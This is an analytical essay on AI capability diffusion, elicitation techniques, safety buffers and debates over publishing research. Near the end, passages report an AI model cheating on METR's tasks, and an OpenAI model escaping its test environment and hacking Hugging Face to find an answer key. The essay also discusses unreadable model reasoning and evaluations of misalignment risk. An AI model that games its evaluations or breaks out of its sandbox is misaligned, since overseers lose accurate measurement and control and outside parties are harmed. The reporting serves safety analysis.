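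Other companies were also moving toward publishing less. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, cites an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly. Anthropic had written that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Wasil and colleagues saw good reason for caution, since a company can publish a finding later but cannot take it back.

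Distillation gives companies another reason to hide their models' full reasoning, because it is valuable training material and a company that shows it to customers also shows it to competitors. Anthropic now looks for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning in bulk, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. It also shares signs of distillation with other labs, so competitors are now cooperating to slow the spread of their models' capabilities.

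These policies suggest that the leading American companies publish less about their methods than they once did, but not how much less. The trend is also uneven. DeepSeek published the method behind R1 and still releases weights and technical reports, and OpenAI develops Codex CLI in the open. Companies seem most willing to share what makes their products more useful to other developers, and least willing to share how they train their best models.

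### What can stay hidden

A prompt that works on a publicly available model is hard to keep secret for long, because anyone with access can try variations until they find something similar. A scaffold that customers run on their own computers is only slightly easier to keep secret. Even without the leak, a competitor could have watched what Claude Code did and imitated much of it.

A company has a much better chance of hiding a scaffold that it runs only on its own servers. Outsiders see the final answer, but not how many drafts the system wrote or how it chose among them. Training recipes are also easier to hide, because outsiders can learn little from a finished model about the data and rewards used to train it. Techniques that a company uses only for its own research, on a model it has not released, are the best protected, because outsiders do not even have the model's answers to train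 on.

Researchers can measure how long a technique stayed secret only after it becomes public, so the known cases make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose a lab discovers ten techniques in a year. Five become public after six months, and the other five stay secret for five years. An observer who looks two years later sees only the first five and concludes that secrets last six months, when the true average is 2.75 years. If the lab keeps discovering ten techniques a year with the same split, it will eventually hold about 27 secrets at any time, while the observer would expect it to hold five.

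That difference matters because a leader's idea lead is the number of secrets it holds. The four dated cases support the optimists on prompts and on scaffolds that customers can inspect, but they provide almost no evidence either way on techniques that labs use only internally.

Wasil and colleagues proposed that labs store unpublished findings in private, time-stamped repositories and release them when it seems safe. They wanted to make publication decisions more careful, but such records would also let researchers find out how long labs had kept techniques secret.

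## Does the same technique give every developer the same gain?

Rivals who know a technique and can run it on their own models may still gain less from it than its discoverer did. The optimists' argument assumes that all developers gain about equally.

### A race to a threshold

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A model's level is the training compute that would give the same performance without any new technique. The leader's model is at 10 and the follower's is at 5. Both levels grow fourfold a year, and a model becomes dangerous at 100. The leader's level has to grow tenfold, which takes log 10 / log 4, or 1.66 years. The follower's has to grow twentyfold, which takes 2.16 years, so the leader crosses the threshold half a year earlier.

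Now someone publishes a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, and both developers adopt it at once. Their effective compute rises to 50 and 25, and they cross the threshold after 0.5 and 1.0 years. The leader is still half a year ahead, as the optimists expect, but everyone has 14 fewer months to prepare, which is what worries the pessimists.

If the technique multiplies the leader's level by a and the follower's by b, the lead at the threshold grows by log(a/b) / log 4 years. Because this depends only on the ratio of the two gains, even a very large gain leaves the lead unchanged if both developers get it equally.

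| Gain from the technique | Leader crosses after | Follower crosses after | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 years | 2.16 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 for both | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 for the leader, 2.5 for the follower | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 2.5 for the leader, 5 for the follower | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | none |
| 5 for the leader alone | 0.5 years | 2.16 years | 1.66 years |

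The lead of 1.66 years lasts only while the technique stays secret. Without the technique, the follower reaches 20 after one year. If it learns the technique at that moment, it jumps to 100 and crosses as early as if it had always had the technique. Keeping the technique secret for less than a year therefore doesn't delay the follower's crossing, while keeping it secret for 18 months delays the crossing by six months.

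*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a similar pattern in the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard dataset cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such savings have an "access effect", because more people can afford a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", because each of them gets better performance for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, even while others catch up with the old ones.

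Pilz and colleagues also described how the biggest spenders lose this advantage when performance on a task nears its ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method can hardly put anyone ahead at that task. A leader close to such a ceiling gains less than a follower, as in the fourth row of the table. The leader also gains less if its model already does on its own what the technique is meant to elicit.

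### Techniques that cost a lot to run

Some techniques multiply the cost of running a model by 80 or even 200, so a poorer developer may not be able to use them fully. Suppose 80 attempts at a task give a gain of 5, and each doubling of attempts raises the gain by the same proportion. A follower that can pay for only 12 attempts then gets a gain of 2.5, and the leader's advantage grows from six months to a year.

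According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The article points out that if a technique benefits both sides equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

Extra inference compute can greatly improve a model's performance. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When testers reran its failures with a larger budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the figure rose to 10.5 hours.

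A weaker model can't always make up the difference by running longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave several models up to 100 million tokens to break into a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

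On the other hand, the followers' models are often cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. A company with a tenth of the money could therefore afford more attempts, at least on tasks its model can solve.

A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so almost anyone can pay for a single attack. Budgets matter much more to a company that wants to run a costly technique for millions of customers, or for thousands of AI agents doing research. Unequal inference compute therefore matters more for whether one actor could dominate than for whether a criminal could do harm.

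In an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, Captain Kyle Dotterrer makes a similar point about armies: "The recipe may be free, but every organization still needs its own kitchen." He compares AI with nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have built even though the physics has been in textbooks for decades. But he thinks AI chips are much harder to keep from a rival than enriched uranium, so he expects the advantage to go to whoever puts shared ideas to use fastest. Bostrom expected hardware to matter more once everyone had the algorithms.

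### Do stronger models gain more?

Early evidence suggested that larger models gain more from the same technique, since step-by-step prompting at first helped only the largest ones. Davidson and colleagues noted that many techniques start to work only above a certain model size, but they did not know how the gains change as training compute grows. If larger models generally gained more, publishing a technique would widen the gap between the leader and developers with smaller models.

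The size limit on reasoning turned out not to be fixed. In 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models on answers from R1, its large reasoning model. Epoch AI's article gives their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, on the harder competition AIME, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Weights in use at a time | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
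| Distilled model, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

A model with 1.5 billion weights can reason well enough to solve most of the MATH problems. It falls much further behind on the harder tests, so size still limits how much a small model benefits. The small model also needed training, whereas the original technique was only a prompt.

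Results with scaffolds are less consistent, and a stronger model doesn't reliably gain more. In Starace's experiments, the planner-actor-rater scaffold helped Claude Opus 4.7 more than the much smaller Haiku 4.5 on the harder tasks, but it barely helped GPT-5.5.

A good scaffold can make up for an older model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the trend for the best model in a simple scaffold with the trend for the best combination of model and scaffold from any developer, both measured on the software benchmark SWE-bench. In late 2024, the elaborate scaffolds raised average success by almost 40%. Historically, each new model in a simple scaffold failed to match the previous generation's best agent, so a developer one generation behind could match a leading developer that had neglected its scaffold. The two trends have since moved closer together, but AISI could not tell whether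 scaffolds had become less useful or the test had become too easy.

The clearest evidence that richer developers gain more from the same technique comes from training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements, including the transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Frontier companies have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers have gained far less.

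*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme formula. Capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of a developer's algorithms and T is its training compute, until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T², however good the algorithms become. Suppose A is 5, the leader's compute is 10 and the follower's is 5. Their capabilities are 50 and 25. If a published discovery raises A to 10, the leader rises to 100 and the follower stays at 25, even though both know about the discovery.

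The formula is deliberately extreme. The paper suggests that the pattern may also have arisen because researchers expected runs to keep growing and developed methods that suit large ones. Nobody has shown a comparable pattern for prompts and scaffolds.

### Models that only their makers can enhance

When a company withholds a model, outsiders cannot apply even a published technique to it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could turn software flaws into working attacks without human help. The company gave access only to selected organisations that defend software, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

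In the threshold example, suppose the leader's public model stands at 10, but it also has an unreleased model at 20. Someone publishes the technique with a gain of 5. The leader applies it to the unreleased model and goes from 20 to 100 at once, a full year before the follower reaches 100. An observer comparing only public models would have expected a lead of half a year. The technique helps both sides equally, but it takes the unreleased model over the threshold before anyone outside knows the model exists.

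Mythos Preview's capabilities did not stay exclusive for long. Five months after Anthropic announced the model, its researchers tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that it too had a strong ability to build complete attacks by itself. But there is no comparable announcement date for models that labs use internally and never mention.

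### Techniques that speed up AI research

The techniques in the example so far each multiply a model's level once. A technique that made AI better at AI research would raise the growth rate instead. If both sides went from growing fourfold a year to sixteenfold, the leader would cross the threshold after 0.83 years and the follower after 1.08. The leader would still be at twice the follower's level, but would now be only three months ahead.

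Keeping such a technique secret has a more lasting effect. Suppose only the leader uses it for a year. The leader grows from 10 to 160 while the follower grows from 5 to 20, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to 8. Once the follower learns the technique, both grow sixteenfold a year and the ratio stays at 8, which is a nine-month lead at that pace. With an ordinary technique, the ratio would return to 2 as soon as the follower learned it.

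Even if every developer knew how to automate research, they might not benefit equally, because a developer with more compute can run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought AI's effect on the leading companies' own research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. Automated research could then widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. The formula with A and T suggests that better algorithms eventually bring no further gain until the developer gets more compute, a limit that would hold back the follower first.

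### How far behind the followers are

If leaders had regularly gained more from new techniques than followers, we would expect followers to have fallen further behind. The best measurements of this gap compare open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier leading model.

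Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at individual releases with a different index. He counted the days from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the beginning of December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

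AISI's July 2026 study tested only hacking. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Open-weight models therefore trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated the gap for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability.

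Another comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, separates 9 public benchmarks from 8 private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were about twice as far behind on the private tests. Their developers may train harder for public tests, so the public results probably understate the gap.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
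| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |

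These methods sometimes show different trends. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. But R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release. The difference between three months and four is too small to establish that open-weight models are falling further behind.

A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes. On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of exploiting known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best models took full control in 20 of 41 cases on average,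 and Kimi K3 did so in none. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and four months before its release AISI had not yet seen the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought.

The largest companies' models are closer to one another in capability than open-weight models are to them. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 on the Capabilities Index. The uncertainty in each score was about as large as the differences between the scores. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored about 152.

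The gap has stayed at several months while reasoning models and agent scaffolds transformed what AI could do. That fits the equal-gains row of the threshold example. At fourfold growth per year, a gap of four to seven months corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6 to 2.2, close to the 2 in the example. But the measurements compare complete systems, so they can't separate a technique's effect from the effects of better data or more compute. Distillation may also hide unequal gains. If a technique multiplies the leader's level by 5 and the follower's by only 2.5, the follower can restore the old ratio by doubling its level through distillation. Epoch AI thought distillation could cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

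All these estimates leave out unreleased models. They are good evidence about what the public can use but weaker evidence about how far ahead the leading lab is.

### Could a lead grow despite imitation?

A follower may keep up in AI capability and still fall behind economically. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article summarising a longer report, defines such an advantage as a situation in which feedback makes an early lead grow until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Past technological leads, such as Britain's in machinery, shrank as others copied them. The article proposes three ways in which AI could be different:

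- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI.
- In a development flywheel, customers' use of a model generates data that improves it, which attracts more use.
- In a hardware moat, the leader spends its income from AI on more compute, which improves its models and lets it serve more customers, which brings in more income.

An advantage in hardware matters most for shared techniques, because it can work even if rivals copy every idea. If a published scaffold makes models worth paying for but needs 80 times the inference compute, the company with the most chips can sell the most access to them and use the proceeds to buy more chips.

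The author simulated a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. An advantage counted as decisive if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40% and 60% of the simulations met both conditions, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital could adjust. The author concludes that a decisive advantage does not require exceptional assumptions.

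The intelligence explosion played a part in 96% of the decisive cases. Only 82 of the 4,000 simulations, about 2%, reached the threshold without it, nearly all through the hardware moat. The development flywheel was almost never enough alone. So the model gives little support to the idea that a lead in shared techniques would grow without limit through ordinary business success.

Each percentage is the share of the chosen combinations that led to a decisive advantage, not a probability, and choosing different combinations would change it. The article describes the results as showing how the feedback works rather than as forecasts. The model also has only two blocs, so it can't represent several companies of similar strength competing for the same customers, as the largest American ones now do.

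The process is also slow. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years through an intelligence explosion, although some simulations took only three, and about 14.5 years through the other routes. A twofold income gap would have to widen by 48% every year to become hundredfold in ten years, and there is no sign yet of such steady widening. Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies had not changed much, but thought that American data-centre construction and limits on chip exports to China could widen it over the next few years.

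Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may be able to train their models continually on user feedback, and that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Both claims are consistent with the feedback loops described as the flywheel and the hardware moat, but neither shows whether those loops are strong enough to keep a leading lab ahead of its imitators.

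An income gap of 100 to 1 would not by itself let anyone dominate the world. The model leaves out military power and alliances, and the follower could respond before the gap grew that large. In one set of simulations, once the follower's income had fallen to a fifth of the leader's, the follower tried to slow the leader's research and restrict the leader's ability to expand. This prevented a decisive advantage in over 90% of the cases driven by the hardware moat or the flywheel, but in only 12% of those driven by an intelligence explosion.

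## Do the jumps come without warning, and does publishing reduce the surprise?

Jumps worry pessimists partly because people may not see them coming. A developer could prepare if it knew roughly how much capability new techniques would add to its models over the next year or two. If nobody can predict that, researchers could instead look for the techniques early and publish them, leaving less hidden capability to surprise people later.

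### How large should a safety buffer be?

A safety buffer is the gap between the capability level a developer considers dangerous and the lower level at which its safeguards start. The gap allows for later techniques that could make a model more capable. Suppose the dangerous level is 100, as in the earlier threshold example. If later techniques might multiply a model's level by 5, the developer should apply its strictest safeguards to any model that tests at 20 or above.

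The buffer has to last until the developer can act again. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retest it after six months and tighten the safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its buffer has to last as long as people are likely to use it. If new techniques multiply a model's level by g each year, a buffer for t years has to be a factor of g^t.

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate that growth rate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment. They wanted to know how much more dangerous a leaked or open-weight model would become as people found better ways to use it. They started from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, added some techniques, dated each one and guessed its gain on an average task. They usually lowered the published figure to allow for tests that favoured the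 technique.

They also allowed for overlap. Toolformer's tools were worth a gain of about 7 by their estimate, but earlier tools already did much of the same work. They therefore raised 7 to the power of 0.3 and counted Toolformer as a further gain of only 1.8. To combine the five kinds of technique, they sorted the totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and calculated

C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

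If M is 1, the gains multiply in full, and if M is 0, only the largest counts. The totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Their full product is about 860 million. Lifland and colleagues set M at 0.6, which gives about 45,000. They estimated the trend at a tenfold increase per year.

The choice of 0.6 was a guess, and they listed other values that seemed defensible. The table shows what each value implies for the total gain by late 2023, for yearly growth and for the size of a buffer:

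| M | Combined gain | Growth per year | Buffer for six months | Buffer for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1,200 | 4 times | 2 | 16 |
| 0.45 | about 5,700 | 6 times | 2.5 | 40 |
| 0.6 | about 45,000 | 10 times | 3.2 | 100 |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million | 40 times | 6.3 | 1,600 |

A company that can retest its model twice a year could tolerate this uncertainty, since the six-month buffers differ by a factor of about three. For an open-weight model, the two-year buffers differ by a factor of 100, so the forecast has little practical use.

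Lifland and colleagues warned against taking the tenfold figure too seriously. Some of the growth came from spending more inference compute, and researchers tested later techniques on newer models, so the trend doesn't show what happens to one model over time. Gains on a fixed model should eventually run out. For example, they thought it was practically impossible for any such technique to make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming.

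The researchers had expected LATS to make the older scaffold ReAct redundant, but on one question-answering test the gain from using both seemed to be at least the product of their separate gains. They mainly recommended testing many combinations of techniques on the same model. They also suggested forecasting test scores directly, because very large compute-equivalent gains are hard to interpret.

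### How forecasts have held up

Forecasting works better for techniques that people already know. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto fitted curves to the scores of dozens of public models. They could use weaker models and simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. They could also predict how much step-by-step prompting and majority voting would help as models improved. Developers can use such curves to foresee that a familiar technique will soon start to work, but the curves contain no information about a technique that nobody has invented.

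Early in 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by the beginning of 2026, agents with little elicitation effort would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and the best agents would score 87%. The first number was too low. A commenter on the 2025 essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* gave a score of 67% for Claude 4 Opus with only a command line, compared with 74% for a more elaborate setup. The second number was a little high, since Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast gap between little elicitation and a lot was 33 percentage points, but in the commenter's figures it was 7. Newer models had apparently learned in training much of what an elaborate setup used to supply.

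METR has based safety judgements on forecasts too. In late 2025 it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. To estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become in the next six months, METR resampled its data on the company's models many times and extended the trend from each sample. It allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had models this good some time before the release. The upper bound for April 2026, set higher than 97.5% of the projections, was 13 hours 25 minutes.

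METR thought even a time horizon approaching 20 hours would be too short for an AI to speed up AI research tenfold, or to survive on its own while people tried to shut it down, so it judged the risk from OpenAI's next models to be low if the trend held. The bound allowed for the time horizon to grow fivefold, but a technique that multiplied it by eight would have taken the model METR had just tested past 20 hours at once. METR acknowledged it could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute.

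METR looked for signs that it was underestimating the model. Raising the budget from 5 million to 32 million tokens per task brought only modest gains, and OpenAI's own scaffold did worse than METR's. These checks covered the techniques METR knew about. For other techniques, it relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not verify, that the company had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve results drastically.

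It is hard to say how well the bound held. By July 2026, the best models did so well on METR's tasks that the benchmark could no longer measure them properly, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents finishing some tasks that take people weeks, but those tasks came from a different benchmark.

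The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo helps run, wrote in 2026 that agents had improved at programming faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how capable an AI must be to automate programming. He had thought it would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he changed that to one year. A buffer can therefore be too small even when the forecast of capability is right, because the dangerous level may be lower than people thought.

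### When low capability is the main safeguard

These errors matter most when a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

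The argument came from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons as separate threats. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low.

Better training or monitoring might still work after a jump in capability, but the argument that a model is safe because it is weak fails as soon as a new scaffold makes the model stronger.

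### What the rules require

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to test their models with state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and extra inference compute. The testers should be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. Signatories also agree to leave a safety margin for abilities the tests missed and for capability gains after the assessment, though the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. They normally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

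Companies have used similar rules. In its first safety framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to set warning levels low enough that a model would not reach a dangerous level before the next test. It planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic has since published broader risk reports, including those of February and August 2026.

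A fixed testing schedule suits gradual progress, but a jump can come a week after a test. Developers would also need to retest their models, including older ones still in use, when someone publishes an important technique.

### Christiano's case for finding the gains early

Even if people can't predict the jumps, they might be able to make them smaller. In 2023, Christiano argued that research on language-model agents, and openness about what they can do, would help. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals (later METR), where staff were debating how much to reveal about their tests.

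Companies were then spending billions on larger models. Christiano reasoned that if they spent only millions on agents, a large overhang of easy gains, which he called "dry tinder", would build up. Once agents became profitable, companies would invest heavily and make all of those gains in a short time. Earlier research would achieve some of them while models were still fairly weak.

He put rough numbers on this. If better agents bring AI progress forward by one day now, there is one day less to prepare. But fewer easy gains remain, so later progress is slower, and he guessed that this adds back half a day of preparation time. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, because researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. By these guesses, the half day gained later is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1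 present day, which equals the day lost.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. If r is the share of a day that comes back and w is the value of a later day in present days, the trade is worthwhile when r × w is greater than 1. Christiano was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9. A later day has to be worth more than about 1.1 present days if r is 0.9, and more than five if r is 0.2. He thought later days might well be worth much more than two present ones, especially for policy.

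In the threshold example, the leader starts at 10 and grows fourfold a year, and the dangerous level is 100. Suppose an undiscovered technique would multiply the leader's level by 5. If someone finds it today, the leader rises to 50, and everyone has six months to study models above that level before one reaches 100. If someone finds it in six months, the leader reaches 100 on the same date, but it jumps there overnight from 20, without warning. If nobody finds it for a year, the world gets six more months, but the leader then jumps from 40 to 200, twice the dangerous level.

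Christiano also favoured agents like AutoGPT because they work through steps written in ordinary language, so people can see what they are doing and intervene. A good scaffold lets a weaker model do a given job, and he thought weaker models were less likely to deceive their developers. He was tentatively positive about better agents overall, but he strongly discouraged people from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety, since companies would do most of that work anyway.

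### The value of knowing what models can do

Christiano's case for publishing test results is stronger and does not depend on his view of agents. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster AI progress. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

A company that underestimates its model may not protect the weights properly, or may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments react to dangerous capabilities mainly when they know about them. Christiano expected most of the risk over the following few years to come from people being taken by surprise.

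Christiano gave several reasons why publishing should do less harm. People who work with models every day already know roughly what they can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. The companies pushing hardest were already short of resources such as compute and trained researchers, so more excitement would not speed them up much. Someone who thinks better agents are bad on balance can accept all of this. One researcher who replied to Christiano was unsure about agents but agreed that the value of understanding capabilities justified sharing much more.

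Publishing the details of a good scaffold is a harder case, because it gives people the technique as well as the warning. Christiano was willing to publish small improvements in agent design when evaluators could not easily separate them from the results. ARC Evals was more cautious, and its report from around the same time left out the details of its agents and the records of what they did.

### Would agents stay understandable?

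Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good, but he objected to the claim that better agents improve safety. He expected companies to train agents end to end, rewarding the whole system for finishing long, complicated tasks. The agent would do more of its planning internally, where people can't inspect it. He also doubted that dividing a task among copies of a model achieved much more than a good prompt. When a reader pointed to Voyager, a scaffold that played Minecraft fairly well, Habryka agreed it was a good example.

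Habryka was largely right about training. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 learned through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek trained its Agent Team mode the same way. Christiano had guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference.

Christiano had also thought that agents might become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success without doing the task properly. But METR caught GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheating on some of METR's tasks. If METR had counted those runs as successes, its estimate of the model's time horizon would have been over an hour longer, at 3 hours 50 minutes. The 80,000 Hours interview describes a worse case, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key.

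Christiano's predictions about whether people can follow what agents do have held up better. He expected that even models trained end to end would reason in steps that look understandable, break tasks into parts and use tools made for humans. Today's programming agents mostly fit this description. METR saw some non-standard language in GPT-5's reasoning and found limited evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used less of it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a 2026 post by a METR employee, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told METR they did not use designs that let a model think in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read. Readable reasoning may still leave out what drove a decision, so this evidence supports only part of Christiano's argument.

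The dry tinder argument requires agents to be neglected, but they need not be understandable. They plausibly were neglected in 2023, but they have since become some of the AI companies' main products. Christiano noted that progress in a field with heavy investment gives back less time later, because less neglected work remains to use up. His guess of half a day is therefore probably too high for programming agents in 2026, though it may still be reasonable for kinds of work that companies have mostly ignored.

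### What would others have tried anyway?

Another reader replied that the effect of a test depends mostly on what people would have done without it. In 2023, someone set up ChaosGPT, an AutoGPT agent with the goal of destroying humanity. If people are about to try such a thing anyway, it is clearly useful for evaluators to try it first, carefully and in a controlled environment. Building a much better version that nobody else would have made soon is probably a bad idea. Many cases fall in between, because nobody knows exactly what others will try.

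A useful way to decide which elicitation techniques to publish is to ask how soon outsiders would find them anyway. Several people found step-by-step prompting on their own, so announcing it would have given little away and warned many people. But outsiders might not find a complicated scaffold that took a company a year to develop for a long time, and publishing it would give them the gain immediately.

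Companies might also compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities, to show that they have the best model. The researcher who raised this problem suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. That would show the public what is possible without ranking the models. ARC Evals had done something similar by reporting how many of its agents completed each task.

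### Is there already an overhang?

Christiano said that if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, it would be extremely important to notice this and slow down progress beyond GPT-4. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that existing models do have a lot of untapped capability. Its author, who had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, points out that when OpenAI released GPT-3, people did not know about most of the abilities they later found in it. Companies now move on to the next model before anyone has fully explored the current one.

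He was pessimistic about safety rules that set a limit on capability, because by the time a test shows that a model has reached the limit, better techniques may be able to take it far beyond. He also saw a dilemma for evaluators such as METR, since poor elicitation makes people feel safer than they should, while publishing good elicitation methods helps everyone build more capable systems.

The commenter who replied in most detail thought the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning draws out much of what a model can do, at least on the kinds of task it practises. For messier work, an evaluator could use the model's performance on those practised tasks as a rough upper limit on what better elicitation would achieve. The commenter thought vast amounts of inference compute might bring capabilities forward by 6 to 12 months, at a much higher cost. With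 fourfold growth a year, that equals a two- to fourfold gain.

Other critics argued from experience with the models. One had watched them fail to understand unfamiliar code or fix difficult bugs. He or she thought the models lacked the intelligence for such work, so scaffolds could help only so much. Another noted that METR had put considerable effort into its own scaffolds and gained little compared with waiting six months for a better model. The essay's author replied that people had also been unable to name GPT-3's hidden abilities in advance.

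A good test, proposed by one commenter, is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if given the best elicitation. UK AISI's comparison of scaffolds partly answers this. It suggests an overhang of about one model generation on software tasks, although the gap has since narrowed.

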